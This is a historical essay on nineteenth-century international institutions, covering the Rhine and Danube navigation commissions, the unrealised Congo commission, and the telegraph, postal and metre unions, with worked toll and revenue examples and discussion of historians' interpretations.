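Membership is another difficulty. Haass and Kupchan chose six members to keep the group manageable. Lascurettes's study group scored countries on eight measures of size, wealth and international standing, and its narrowest list had ten members, adding Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Müller would accept an even larger body, perhaps the G20, because he thinks every region needs a seat, though he admits it would be less efficient.

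Müller sees leaders as the weakest point of a new concert. In 2019, he judged the rulers of the most powerful states unlikely to accept the restraint it requires. He thought only a sweeping change of leaders or a catastrophe on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars would change enough minds, but a new concert would be meant to prevent such a catastrophe. In February 2022, eleven months after Haass and Kupchan published their plan for a concert, Russia, one of its six proposed members, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

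## River commissions on the Rhine and the Danube

A boat on an international river passes through several states, and any one of them can tax it, stop it or let the channel silt up. To prevent this, governments created a commission for the Rhine in 1815 and another for the mouth of the Danube in 1856. These commissions had work to do every year, unlike the Concert of Europe's conferences, which dispersed after dealing with a crisis. Both commissions existed to keep navigation free, but their members gave them very different powers.

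### Three degrees of delegation

The weakest kind of commission is a *forum*, where delegates negotiate and draft rules that each government may accept or reject. A *supervisor* inspects the works that members carry out on their own stretches of the river, sets common targets and complains about states that miss them, but the members still control and pay for the works. An *operator* carries out the works itself, with its own staff and revenue, under rules that take effect without each member's ratification.

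| | Forum | Supervisor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | Each government, by ratifying | Governments, on the commission's advice | The commission, by vote |
| Who carries out the works? | Each state | Each state, under inspection | The commission's engineers |
| Who pays? | Each state | Each state | Shipowners, through the commission's dues |
| Example | Rhine after 1815 | Rhine from about 1849 | Mouth of the Danube after 1856 |

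River governance can weaken as well as strengthen over time. In 1804 the Rhine already had a body that ran operations on the river, eleven years before it had a forum where states could discuss it.

### One toll in place of thirty-two

By the late seventeenth century, traders along the Rhine increasingly preferred muddy roads to the river. Klemann (2013), in *The Central Commission for the Navigation on the Rhine, 1815-1914*, blames taxes, regulations and discrimination against foreign boats. The states along the river discussed reform at Frankfurt but gave up in 1724.

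A hypothetical example shows why reform was hard. Suppose a river carries 1 unit of traffic when it is free and 1 − *T* when the tolls along it add up to *T*. A single authority would earn *T*(1 − *T*), which peaks at 1/4 when *T* is 1/2 and half the traffic remains. If seven states set their tolls separately, each ignores the trade its toll takes from the other six and ends up charging 1/8 (with *n* states, 1/(*n* + 1)). The tolls then add up to 7/8, only 1/8 of the traffic remains, and the states together earn 7/64, less than half of what a single authority would collect.

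Free navigation is a cooperation problem. All seven would gain from sharing the proceeds of a single toll, but if six abolish their tolls, the seventh can raise its own to 1/2 and earn 1/4, sixteen times as much as before.

France conquered the left bank of the Rhine in 1794, and in 1804 it pressed the Holy Roman Empire to accept a charter for the river. Under the charter, a director-general regulated shipping and collected a single charge in place of the 32 tolls between the Swiss and Dutch borders. The French government would have preferred no charge, but it needed the revenue to compensate the princes who had lost their thrones on the left bank. According to the *History* published by today's Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine (CCNR), the revenue was also meant for improving the channel and the towpaths. An international court heard disputes. Cologne and Mainz kept their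 old right to make every passing cargo change boats.

### Sixteen years of deadlock

The charter lost its backing when Napoleon fell. The Dutch ruler, William I, brought back the old tolls in December 1813, a month after he returned from exile. The peace treaty of 1814 then opened the Rhine to free navigation from the point where it became navigable "jusqu'à la mer" ("as far as the sea"), and limited charges to the cost of upkeep.

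At Vienna, France proposed a commission with the director-general's powers and the right to decide by majority, and Prussia agreed. The smaller states refused because they would have lost part of their sovereignty. The resulting commission had seven members: Baden, Bavaria, France, Hesse-Darmstadt, Nassau, the Netherlands and Prussia. It was to meet for one month a year. The negotiators expected it to settle the remaining questions of principle in a few sessions, but this took until 1831.

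Much of the quarrel concerned those four French words. The Dutch read them as "to the sea", not "into the sea", which meant that free navigation ended where the tide became measurable and the king could tax everything beyond that point. They also insisted that the Rhine continued only through the Lek, a branch that boats could hardly use, although the Waal had been the main branch since the seventeenth century. The merchants of Amsterdam and Rotterdam backed this reading because they wanted to buy and resell Germany's imports rather than let them pass through. The government could not ban transit without breaking the Vienna settlement, so it taxed transit instead.

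Prussia did not keep to the Vienna settlement either. It had promised to end the forced change of boats at Cologne, but it kept the rule because it had little else to offer the Dutch in exchange for lower taxes. In 1818 Prussia and Hesse-Darmstadt refused even an interim agreement. Prussia also wanted the same deal to cover fishing, coastal shipping and import duties, which the other members considered outside the commission's responsibilities.

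The commission was of little use to Prussia at this stage. In 1817 it decided that it had no authority over the Dutch transit taxes, and it later pressed Prussia to give way over Cologne. Baden, Bavaria and Nassau sided with the Dutch, partly out of fear of Prussia. Prussia appealed to the great powers at the Congress of Verona in 1822, but Britain only suggested that the powers explain to the Dutch what the treaty required. From 1825 to 1829 the Prussian commissioner stayed away. Chambas (2022), in *La Commission centrale pour la navigation du Rhin*, dates his absence from 1820 and describes the commission as paralysed. Klemann notes that the other members kept meeting, and that Nassau and Bavaria raised their tolls in 1828.

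Even so, the members agreed on police rules for the whole river in 1817 and on rules for steamships in 1830. On such administrative matters they came to accept majority decisions in practice, while avoiding discussion of the principle. These were mostly coordination problems, and no member's revenue depended on how they were settled.

Klemann attributes the long deadlock to relative gains, since Prussia and the Netherlands were each concerned with which of them would profit more from a deal. In 1828 Prussia formed a customs union with Hesse-Darmstadt, and by 1829 it was plainly stronger than the Netherlands. A concession on the river could no longer change that, so the two governments drafted a compromise and sent it to the commission. The timing also fits a simpler explanation. High charges were driving south German and Swiss trade overland to the French port of Le Havre, so the quarrel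 was increasingly costly to both sides.

After a further delay caused by the Belgian revolt, the members signed the Mainz Convention in March 1831. It lowered the tolls, limited the Dutch levy to a fixed charge and recognised the Waal as part of the Rhine. It also abolished the forced change of boats and the monopolies of the skippers' guilds at Cologne and Mainz. Prussia had proposed majority voting, this time with exceptions to reassure the smaller states, but important decisions still required unanimity.

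### Railways and a deeper channel

The CCNR describes the commission from 1831 to 1868 as "a standing diplomatic conference", whose proposals took effect only when governments ratified them. Steam navigation gave it its most important new task. A horse on a good towpath could pull a boat weighing about 50 tons with its cargo. Steam tugs removed that limit, but larger barges needed a deeper channel. Engineers deepened the river by narrowing it, while skippers under sail wanted it wide enough to tack. During the revolution of 1848, skippers and the men who worked the towing horses fired rifles at steamers, and the commission discussed a proposal to stop licensing new steamers.

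The Dutch government would not support the proposal, because it feared railways more. A line between Cologne and Antwerp had opened in 1843, giving the Rhineland its first route to the sea that avoided Dutch ports. The Dutch had fought for their transit taxes since 1815, but they now asked the other states to abolish all tolls, and in 1851 they abolished their own. Prussia, Baden and Bavaria began to favour further cuts. Hesse-Darmstadt and Nassau could not afford to lose the income, and they blocked reform until the states agreed on lower tolls in 1861. The Dutch gesture was weak because, as the invented toll figures show, a state that gives up its toll alone leaves more for the others to take.

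Supervision of the channel also began in these years. The Mainz Convention had provided for regular inspections, but none took place until the Prussian commissioner, worried about the railways, called for one in 1847. After a journey in 1849, the commissioners of Prussia, Nassau and Hesse-Darmstadt complained about the Dutch stretch, where the Waal was little more than a metre deep in places. The next year the Dutch interior minister, Rudolf Thorbecke, began a programme to narrow and deepen it.

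In 1861 engineers from all the member states travelled the river together and set minimum depths at low water: 1.5 metres from Strasbourg to Mannheim, 2 metres from Mannheim to Koblenz, 2.5 metres from Koblenz to Cologne and 3 metres from Cologne to the sea. A loaded barge could then go from Rotterdam to Mannheim without transferring its cargo. Each state still did its own building, and the commission's engineers came back regularly to check the work. Jean-Marie Woehrling, a former secretary-general of the commission, thinks the commission's discussions won promises of work that the treaty's rather weak clauses could not have secured (*The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine*, 2013). It helped that depth is easy to verify, because no state could falsely claim to have dug a channel that the other members' engineers were about to measure.

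Between 1852 and 1882 Prussia spent 20 million guilders on the Rhine and the Netherlands spent 35 million. The Dutch first hoped that a narrower river would scour its own bed, but the clay was too sticky, and in the 1870s they had to accept the cost of dredging. By the later 1880s they had almost reached the target depth of 3 metres.

The effect on costs was large. Between 1870 and 1880, moving a ton of goods one kilometre by rail cost 50 to 150 per cent more than moving it by Rhine barge. The difference grew to 228 per cent in 1883, 452 per cent in 1901 and 659 per cent by 1913, when rail cost more than seven times as much. German rail rates fell by 55 per cent between 1860 and 1913, but Rhine freight rates fell by 82 per cent. Klemann attributes the difference to scale, as one steam tug could now pull a train of barges carrying up to 6,000 tons. Better tugs and steel barges were part of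 the reason, but they needed water more than a metre deep.

### Did the commission serve Prussia?

Klemann concludes that from 1831 the commission was an instrument of Prussia, which used it to get the river deepened in places where Prussia itself had no authority. His best evidence comes from 1866, when Prussia defeated Austria and its German allies. Prussia annexed Nassau, which had defended its tolls since 1815 and could not pay for its share of the works. In the peace negotiations, Bavaria, Baden and Hesse-Darmstadt had to accept free navigation and the commission's supervision of the works.

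During the 1868 negotiations at Mannheim over Rhine navigation, the Dutch objected to a draft giving every Rhine state control over engineering works connected with the river's water, because it would have covered the Holland Waterline, on which their country's defence depended. Their delegation walked out. Newspapers close to the Prussian government then asked in passing whether modern Europe needed an independent Netherlands. The Dutch gave in, and the Mannheim Convention of October 1868 banned all tolls on Rhine navigation.

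Prussian force explains how the last tolls disappeared, but it does not explain the deeper channel nearly as well. The Dutch changed their river policy in 1850, and the engineers agreed on their targets in 1861, five years before Prussia took Nassau. By then most members wanted the same thing, because the railways threatened them all. The Dutch also spent more than Prussia, although they had their own reasons to keep traffic flowing to Rotterdam.

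The commission sometimes restrained even Prussia, its strongest member. In the 1850s a railway company planned a bridge in the Prussian city of Cologne with about 15 metres of clearance, too low for many masts. Skippers, chambers of commerce and several Rhine states protested, and the commission held an extra meeting in 1858. After long negotiations Prussia made a small concession and accepted a higher bridge, and skippers received compensation for refitting their boats with masts they could lower.

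The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine (CCNR) records that any state could still veto common regulations after 1868, so Prussia did not get majority rule even at the height of its power. The commission did have authority over individual cases, which boatmen could appeal to it from national courts. Chambas reports that complaints became so numerous after 1868 that the commission often told people to finish their cases in national courts first.

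Woehrling divides the history differently. He thinks Prussia dominated the commission until 1868 and used it to discipline the other German states, and that the Dutch then used it as protection against German control. His account of the early period is hard to reconcile with the 1820s, when Prussia could not win over even Nassau. But Woehrling, who used to run the commission, also admits that governments made all the major political decisions outside it. That fits the events of 1829, when two governments agreed on the terms first, and of 1866, when an army settled the matter.

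### The campaign to bring back tolls

France lost its seat on the Rhine commission when Germany took Alsace in 1871. Every remaining member except the Netherlands now belonged to the German Empire. If the commission only served its strongest member, its rules should have changed as soon as powerful Germans wanted them to.

Several groups soon campaigned for river tolls. Landowners east of the Elbe could not match the price of American and Ukrainian grain, which cheap river transport brought to the Ruhr, and the ports of Hamburg and Bremen were losing trade to Rotterdam. Railways and factories far from the water joined the campaign. Franz Ulrich, a railway manager, argued that the state taxed railways but let shippers use the river for free, so taxpayers everywhere subsidised the firms near it.

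He had a point about fairness, but a toll would not have achieved what his allies wanted. Klemann cites research showing that a toll large enough to recover the hidden subsidy would have raised Rhine freight rates by only 11 per cent. In 1901 rail freight cost about 5.5 times as much as river freight, and with the toll it would still have cost about five times as much.

The Rhine stayed free of tolls. The Mannheim Convention forbade them, and the Dutch government reminded Germany of its obligations. Coal and steel companies on the Rhine and Ruhr, which depended on imported ore, also lobbied against tolls. Klemann thinks the German government had no interest in damaging the commission or quarrelling with the Dutch, whose ports handled much of Germany's trade.

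The convention and the coal and steel companies of the Ruhr both worked against tolls, so their influence is hard to separate. As Klemann describes it, the German constitution allowed tolls on a waterway if the money went to maintain or improve that waterway, so it would have permitted roughly the charge that Ulrich could justify. The convention ruled out even that charge, gave the Netherlands a say in a question of German taxation, and gave the industrial lobby a legal argument to add to its economic one. Nobody can know whether the convention would have held if the companies had wanted tolls too.

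### An operator at the mouth of the Danube

Russia controlled the mouth of the Danube before the Crimean War, and Western merchants and governments accused it of neglecting the channel. The peace treaty of 1856 led to the transfer of the delta to the Ottoman Empire and set up the European Commission of the Danube to clear the channel. Its members were Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia (later Italy) and the Ottoman Empire. Britain, France and Sardinia had no land on the river but were interested in its trade, especially the grain shipped from Danube ports to western Europe.

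The powers intended the European Commission to be temporary and planned to hand the river over to a commission of riparian states. The riparian commission was never ready to take over, so the powers extended the European Commission's term in 1866 and again in 1871. *The European Commission of the Danube, 1856–1948* (Ardeleanu, 2020) traces how the European Commission used the time to acquire most of the powers of a small government.

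The member states set out the Danube commission's powers in a Public Act of 1865. Édouard Engelhardt, the French commissioner, explained how they differed from the Rhine commission's in a report the following year. On the Rhine, a decision bound the members once they had all ratified it, and each state enforced it in its own waters. On the Danube, a decision was binding as soon as the commission had voted for it.

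The Ottoman government appointed an inspector-general for the Danube and a captain for the port of Sulina, who gave judgment in the sultan's name. But they had to apply the commission's rules, and the commission supervised them and heard appeals against their sentences. Ship captains of any nationality had to obey, and if they refused, a warship from their own country stationed at the river mouth could force them to.

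The commission charged shipowners dues at Sulina, which brought in about 900,000 francs a year by the mid-1860s. The dues could not finance the first works, because few large ships would come until the channel was deeper. The Ottoman government advanced money for the early years, and the commission later borrowed from banks and issued bonds. Under the Public Act, the commission could charge only what it needed to cover its costs, had to publish its accounts every year, and had to let the seven powers review the rate every five years with a view to lowering it. The act also made the commission's works and staff neutral in wartime.

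A sandbar blocked the Sulina mouth of the Danube. Charles Hartley, the engineer of the European Commission of the Danube, built two piers out into the sea to keep the current strong enough to sweep the sand into deep water. Many engineers expected this to fail, but the depth over the bar increased from less than 9 feet in 1856 to between 15 and 17 feet in 1861. Hartley had preferred another branch, the St George, as the better long-term choice, but most of the commissioners opposed it, partly because of the cost and partly because the commission might soon cease to exist.

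### Fewer wrecks, with some doubts about the figures

Ardeleanu gives the number of ships lost on the lower river and off the delta:

| Years | Wrecks | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1855–1860 | 120 | 20 |
| 1861–1870 | 71 | 7.1 |
| 1871–1880 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 1881–1890 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 1891–1900 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1901–1914 | 3 | 0.2 |

The commission kept precise records only from 1861, so the first row is less reliable than the rest. The table also leaves out 46 lost lighters, the barges that carried grain to ships waiting offshore. Steamships were safer than sailing ships in Black Sea storms, but they took over on the Danube only after the 1870s, when most of the improvement had already happened.

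Comparing wrecks near Sulina with those along the rest of the delta coast gives a better idea of what the works achieved. In the anchorage outside Sulina, wrecks fell 95 per cent, from about ten a year in 1855–1860 to one every two years in the 1870s. Along the rest of the coast they fell 77 per cent, from seven a year to 1.6. Better ships and calmer weather would have helped in both places, but the piers mattered most at Sulina. The commission's lighthouses and pilots may account for some of the improvement along the rest of the coast.

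Trade grew too. William Monroe, who advised the American government on the Balkans in 1918, reported that the total tonnage of ships using the river had increased fivefold and their average size tenfold. If both figures are right, about half as many ships were calling as before. That alone would have halved the number of wrecks, but wrecks fell by far more.

### Whose sovereignty did the powers delegate?

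The Ottoman government resisted the Public Act for years because it put foreigners in charge of Ottoman territory. The other six commissioners distrusted Ottoman officials, whom they regarded as corrupt, and asked their ambassadors in Constantinople to press the government to accept the act. One argument was that Europe had given the sultan the delta in the first place. By 1866, according to Ardeleanu, people were already calling the commission "a state within a state". It had its own flag, land and buildings, and a fleet of about thirty vessels. Engelhardt defended these powers as necessary in a lawless region, though Ardeleanu warns that he was praising his own work.

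Romania inherited the dispute when it became independent in 1878 and received the delta, where the Congress of Berlin decided that the commission would be completely independent of the Romanian authorities. Few countries gained more from the commission's works, since grain made up more than 80 per cent of Romania's exports and its main ports lay on this stretch of the river. In 1881 King Charles I said that his country would accept the strictest regulations and the most rigorous control, provided that Romanian authorities applied the rules in Romanian waters. When the great powers agreed on a regime for the river in London in 1883, Romania refused to accept it.

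This casts doubt on the idea that states delegate most where the problem most requires it. The Rhine also had sandbanks, tolls and quarrelling neighbours, yet its small states kept their veto because they took part in the negotiations when the powers designed the commission. On the Danube, six of the seven members gave up very little themselves, because they were giving a joint body authority over someone else's territory.

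In *‘Conquest from barbarism’*, the international relations scholar Joanne Yao argues that nineteenth-century Europeans used control of nature to rank states by how civilised they were. A civilised state had to master its own territory and meet its obligations to others. Western observers believed Russia had failed to tame the Danube, which weakened its claim to govern the river's mouth. A scientific commission would supply the missing civilised authority. Döring (2023), reviewing *Ideal River*, Yao's book on the Rhine, Danube and Congo commissions, summarises her broader claim that such projects shaped ideas of sovereignty and international organisation and contributed to a Eurocentric order.

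The commission's own celebrations support her reading. At a banquet in 1861 to mark the completion of the first piers, a French author called it a monument of Europe's love for "the oriental peoples". But the sandbar and the wrecks were real, and Western governments could have wanted a safe channel for their grain ships without any theory of civilisation. The theory better explains why they felt entitled to run the channel themselves instead of paying the Ottoman Empire to do it.

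### The Congo commission that never met

At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the powers tried to repeat the experiment in Africa by adopting a navigation act for the Congo. Its preamble, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database, extends to the Congo the principles agreed at Vienna and since applied "especially to the Danube". The act provided for an international commission. In wartime the commission's works would be inviolable, and merchant ships of every nation, including those at war, could go on using the river. A paper presented to La Chambre, the lower house of the Belgian parliament, praised the scheme as a remarkable model of river law.

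In February 1885, the junior foreign minister Lord Edmond Fitzmaurice told the British Parliament that nobody had yet taken steps to set up the Congo commission (Hansard 1885). In 1903, when he was out of office, he asked whether the government would propose setting it up (Hansard 1903). His successor replied that there was no good reason to raise the matter, because no one had complained about difficulties navigating the river.

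Shipowners on the Danube had been losing about twenty vessels a year, and governments had just fought a war over the region. No comparable group of shippers was pressing for a commission on the Congo, and King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled most of the river's basin, had little reason to invite one. Under the British test, only complaints about navigation counted, and the people who lived along the river could hardly make those.

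## Technical unions for the telegraph, the post and measurement

River commissions managed particular stretches of water. Telegrams, letters and units of measurement could cross any frontier, so governments that wanted common rules for them needed bodies with far more members. They founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, the General Postal Union in 1874 (renamed the Universal Postal Union in 1878) and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in 1875.

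These bodies have encouraged the hope that governments divided by politics can still agree on technical matters. That hope holds up fairly well for codes and equipment, but poorly for prices, membership and the wartime use of cables.

### The form of a message and its content

*Standardisation* between states means making equipment, units or procedures alike so that separate national systems can work together. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes between measurement, quality and compatibility standards. The metre is a measurement standard, and a shared telegraph code is a compatibility standard because it lets one network connect to another.

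Regulating how people use a technology is a different task, because it means deciding who may send a message, what it may contain and what purpose it may serve. Two countries can accept the same envelopes and postage even if one of them opens every letter.

At a postal conference in Paris in 1863, delegates from fifteen countries drew up rules for the form in which mail travelled but refused to make any for its content (John, 2015, *Projecting Power Overseas*). A Spanish delegate argued that no international body could stop a country from barring publications that threatened public order.

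### Sending a telegram before the unions

Clerks at Strasbourg passed telegrams across a table, and senders faced difficulties too. *The cost of a telegram* (Richardson, 2015) describes what a sender in Britain had to arrange to get a message to the continent: one of several inland companies, a cable company for the Channel, a route across Europe, and delivery at the other end by post, on foot or on horseback.

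Each system had its own minimum charge and its own limit on the number of words, so the sender had to write to suit the strictest system on the route. The sender might also have to use a particular language, because the operators along the route had to be able to read the text. At each handover one operator decoded the message and another coded it again, which introduced errors. If a telegram arrived as nonsense, the sender could recover the fee but not the value of any business lost.

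Prices were another obstacle. In an 1885 speech included in ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015), the Norwegian telegraph director, Carsten Tank Nielsen, recalled that administrations had kept domestic telegrams cheap and tried to balance their budgets by charging as much as possible for foreign and transit traffic. These charges resembled the old tolls on the Rhine.

### From two regional unions to one treaty

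Austria, Bavaria, Prussia and Saxony founded the Austro-German Telegraph Union in 1850, and other German states and the Netherlands soon joined. In 1851 the members agreed to connect their wires at the frontiers, which would remove the need for border clerks, and to use Morse's apparatus on all international lines. According to Richardson, Prussia also wanted the telegraph to bind the other German states to itself and to help it deploy its army, so it was wary of admitting countries that were not close allies.

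Belgium, France, Sardinia, Spain and Switzerland formed the West European Telegraph Union in 1855. They copied most of the German union's convention but undercut its prices. Richardson estimates that both the fixed charge for a telegram and the charge per kilometre were about half the German rates. The minimum charge also covered 15 words instead of 20, which made short telegrams cheaper still.

The unions divided their income differently too. The German union pooled the revenue from international telegrams and shared it according to the length of each member's lines, which rewarded members for building more. The western union shared its revenue according to how far telegrams travelled through each country.

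Suppose three states earn 100 francs from telegrams that travel 400 kilometres in the first state, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. Their networks are 6,000, 1,000 and 3,000 kilometres long. The middle state receives 10 francs if the money is divided by network length, and 20 if it is divided by distance travelled. Switzerland was such a middle state. Its telegraph service would have lost money on domestic telegrams alone, but income from foreign messages passing through covered the loss.

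Some countries belonged to both unions, and members of the two kept negotiating with each other. Belgium, France and Prussia signed a convention at Brussels in June 1858, and eleven more states had joined it by 1861. In September 1858 the western union held a conference at Berne to create a single European union. The German union did not attend, but it had asked the Swiss hosts to draft a text that every state could accept, and it joined the resulting convention in 1859.

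In 1864 France invited governments to Paris to replace the overlapping telegraph conventions with a single one. *The Micro-politics of International Commissions* (2025) reports that France at first meant to leave Austria out. Switzerland persuaded the French to include it, mainly by pointing out that Austria's network was the route to the East, where France was acquiring colonies.

Twenty states took part in the conference, which opened on 1 March 1865. The diplomats left most of the work to a committee of telegraph officials, which started from a French draft and met sixteen times. Each delegation had one vote, and a simple majority decided. Only 11 of the convention's 63 articles were new. The delegates chose the French franc as the unit for international accounts and replaced zone-based charges with a single rate for each country, with a few exceptions, such as the remote parts of Russia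 and the Ottoman Empire. They signed the convention on 17 May, and it took effect on 1 January 1866.

The German union continued until 1871, and its members formed a single area for charges inside the larger union.

### A stable convention and changeable rules

The founders followed the German union, which in 1857 had divided its rules between a convention and service regulations. The convention's lasting commitments included the public's right to send telegrams and the secrecy of correspondence.

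Periodic conferences kept the rules up to date. At St Petersburg in 1875, the members adopted a new convention and decided to send only specialists to later conferences. They did not replace that convention until 1932, but they revised the regulations repeatedly. The Berlin conference of 1885 added the first international rules for telephones, nine years after Alexander Graham Bell patented his device. ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Paris, 1890)* records another revision of the rules and charges attached to the 1875 convention.

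In 1865 France proposed that the telegraph union have a permanent commission, with a delegate from every member, to map the networks and deal with problems in the service. The other governments refused and asked the French telegraph administration only to draw the map. At Vienna in 1868 Switzerland suggested an office under a director to handle the paperwork, and the members agreed. This bureau opened in Berne the next year, according to ITU's *Foundations for international cooperation and communications*. It collected statistics and circulated information, and in 1890 the members asked it to compile an official vocabulary for telegrams in code.

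A state that passed a telegram to its neighbour owed it the charge from their common border to the destination, and the neighbour owed the next state the charge for the rest of the route. To save labour, the administrations counted telegrams rather than words. Every quarter they settled only the difference between what they owed each other, and they did not reopen the accounts for errors of less than 1 per cent.

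The telegraph union had twenty founding members. ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Berlin, 1885)* lists 32 participating countries, and the union's successor now has 194 members.

### Letters without an account for each one

The countries at the 1863 postal conference generated about 95 per cent of the world's correspondence. John Kasson, an American postal official turned politician, had the idea for the meeting. He first planned to hold it in Brussels but moved it to Paris, probably to please the French, who could obstruct almost any reform because so much European mail crossed their territory.

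France charged high transit fees on foreign mail that crossed its territory. Sending a letter across France in a sealed bag cost much more than delivering one from Lille to Marseille. The post office used the surplus to keep domestic postage low, and French officials defended this as a transfer from the rich to the poor. Britain had cheap postage at home but also expected a profit from foreign mail. The United States ran its post office at a large loss because its lawmakers regarded access to information as a public good.

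A common rate would therefore have forced at least some governments to change what they used the post for. In 1863 the delegates agreed on 31 principles to guide future treaties between pairs of countries, but they did not attempt to set a common rate or create a union.

Twenty-two countries founded a postal union at Berne in 1874. They agreed to treat their combined territory as a single area for exchanging letters, with a common basic rate. Each country kept the postage it collected, so the recipient's country delivered the letter without a share of the money. The rule relied on people answering their mail, which would roughly balance the work between countries.

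An imprecise rule could be better than an accurate one if accuracy costs more than the error it corrects. Suppose one country sends another a million letters a year and gets 1.1 million back, and delivering a letter costs 5 centimes. The first country delivers 100,000 more letters than the second, at an extra cost of 5,000 francs a year. Counting all 2.1 million letters at half a centime each would cost 10,500 francs, more than twice the amount being corrected.

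This reasoning fails for a country that mail only passes through, because it carries the letters without selling the stamps. The postal union therefore retained transit payments, at fixed rates. France had the most to lose from lower fees and applied the treaty only from January 1876, six months after the other members.

Histories of the postal union usually give most of the credit to the Prussian administrator Heinrich von Stephan. John thinks they neglect Kasson and the United States, and that Prussia played only a supporting role in the first conference, in 1863. He makes a good case about that conference's origins, but the conference changed no existing postal regulations, so it is weaker evidence about who built the union eleven years later.

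### A shared laboratory for the metre

Before its revolution, France had about 250,000 local weights and measures. A pound of wheat could differ from a pound of flour, and feudal lords who controlled the standards used them to extract fees. The revolutionary government adopted the metric system in 1795, promising it would serve all people for all time. Many French people did not want it. Shopkeepers rounded prices up when they converted them, artisans marked the old units on their new tools, and in 1812 Napoleon allowed traditional measures again. France made metric units compulsory once more in 1840.

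Demand for a common system of measurement came later from science, trade and the post. The World Bank credits the 1863 postal conference with persuading the countries attending to use metric weights for mail. Seventeen states, including the United States but not Britain, signed the Metre Convention in 1875.

The convention set up a laboratory near Paris, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which kept the reference metre and kilogram. The bureau compared metal copies with these prototypes and sent the copies to member states with certificates of accuracy. A national laboratory could then use its copy to check its country's instruments. With only a written definition, two countries could both have adopted the metre and still have used rods of slightly different length.

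| | Telegraph union | Postal union | Metre Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Paris, 1865 | Berne, 1874 | Paris, 1875 |
| Founding members | 20 | 22 | 17 |
| What members shared | A code, procedures and a table of charges | A basic rate and the right to send mail across one another's territory | Prototypes of the metre and the kilogram |
| Who paid whom | States settled the difference every quarter | Each kept its own postage but paid for transit | Members jointly paid for the laboratory |
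| Main work of the office | Information and statistics | Information | Measuring and testing |

The United States could sign because the convention did not require anyone to use the metre in trade. Neither the United States nor Britain ever fully adopted the metric system, which took more than a century to spread around the world. The laboratory made the metre more reliable, but governments still had to decide whether to require its use.

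### Did technical questions escape politics?

Some evidence from the 1865 Paris conference suggests that telegraph officials could cooperate despite wars between their countries. Prussia's delegate, General Franz von Chauvin, had directed battlefield telegraphs in the war against Denmark the year before. At the conference he told his Danish counterpart, Peter Faber, that he had never seen a telegraph system as well organised as Denmark's. In 1866 Chauvin did the same job in Prussia's war against Austria, another founding member of the union. The union still met in Vienna in 1868.

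Tariffs were harder to keep out of politics, because a lower charge for the public meant less revenue for some treasury. *The Micro-politics of International Commissions* quotes the instructions the Swiss government gave its delegates in 1865. The delegates were to support generous rules for traffic in general but never lose sight of the revenue, and to bring as many foreign telegrams as possible through Switzerland. The Swiss, who worked harder than almost anyone for a European telegraph union, also stood to earn a good deal from it.

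Governments also kept control over what people could send. The convention that Belgium, France and Prussia developed in the 1850s let a state block any telegram it considered immoral or a threat to public security, and the 1865 convention preserved this right. Coded telegrams raised the same concern because clerks could not read them to censor them. Richardson says the new union allowed private individuals to send coded telegrams for the first time. According to *The Micro-politics of International Commissions*, this depended on each administration's rules. The two accounts are compatible if the convention permitted private codes without obliging any government to accept them.

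Tworek and Müller, two historians of communications, find that members of both the postal and telegraph unions agreed on equipment and how to run it, but not on content or on what should happen to the network in wartime. They conclude that coordinating technical standards has historically worked better than trying to regulate content or users.

States probably agreed readily because the common rules required them to give up little, not because the subjects were technical. Governments chose which questions to send to the experts, and they held back many on which they expected to disagree. Transit charges were as technical as voltages, with their own formulas and tables, but governments argued about them for decades.

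Membership depended on who owned the telegraph network. Britain had one of the most important networks in Europe, but France did not invite it in 1865 because private companies ran the service. Britain nationalised its inland telegraphs in 1870 and joined soon afterwards. In the United States a private company, Western Union, gained a near-monopoly by buying its competitors, and the country stayed out of the telegraph union for the rest of the century.

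Private companies owned most of the undersea cables that linked the union's members, so the union could not ignore them altogether. The conference at Rome in 1871–72 let them take part, as ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871-1872)* records, but they had no vote. Members had also promised to apply the union's rules, as far as possible, to companies under their authority.

This gave the union little control over the price of telegrams sent by undersea cable. Cable companies described their business as a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, and argued that it could survive only on high prices and few messages. Tworek and Müller explain that the companies used this argument to defeat two campaigns for cheaper telegrams, one led by the telegraph union and the other by the British politician Henniker Heaton, who sought a penny rate for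 cables within the British Empire.

### Colonies with votes of their own

The unions admitted telegraph and postal administrations that did not belong to sovereign states. India joined the telegraph union before Britain did, and Egypt took part while it was still formally Ottoman territory. The same treaty bound all members in the same way, and the historian Douglas Howland, in *An alternative mode of international order*, treats this formal equality as a real departure from the great-power diplomacy of the time.

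Other historians confirm that this was common. Ravndal (2016), in *From an Inclusive to an Exclusive International Order*, finds colonies and semi-sovereign countries among the individual members of nineteenth-century organisations and contrasts these with the organisations founded after 1945. *An anomaly among anomalies or an international norm* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) points out that many European colonies already belonged to the telegraph and postal unions when India and the British Dominions sought to enter the League of Nations in 1919, which an American legal adviser called "an anomaly among anomalies".

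But a colonial seat could also give an empire an extra vote. In a union of 20 members that decides by simple majority, an empire with one vote needs the support of 10 of the other 19 members to reach 11 votes. If five of its colonies join and vote as it tells them, a majority becomes 13 of 25 votes. The empire then controls six votes and needs only seven of the same 19 members.

When governments wrote the first convention on radio telegraphy in 1906, they allowed colonies to count as separate members but limited any government and its colonies to six votes in total. The cap makes sense only if they expected colonies to vote with the empire that ruled them.

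India had a vote in the telegraph union before Britain joined, so at first its vote could not duplicate a British one. Its administration also had its own lines and revenue to defend. But British officials ran that administration, and membership gave the people of India no say in its decisions. Howland is right that the unions treated their member administrations as equals, but that equality did not extend to the peoples they served, and colonial rule limited even the administrations' independence.

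### Who chose the standard?

The telegraph payoff table has two matching outcomes, each better for one state than for the other. Both lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where no state can gain without another losing. In *Global Communications and National Power*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argues that disputes over international communications are usually about which point on this frontier to choose. He attributes the results to the parties' interests and relative power.

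Krasner's examples are mainly from the twentieth century, including radio, television and satellites, but his argument also explains some of what happened in 1865. France called the conference and wrote the draft, and its currency became the unit of account. But France did not get the permanent commission it wanted, in a meeting where Württemberg's vote counted as much as its own.

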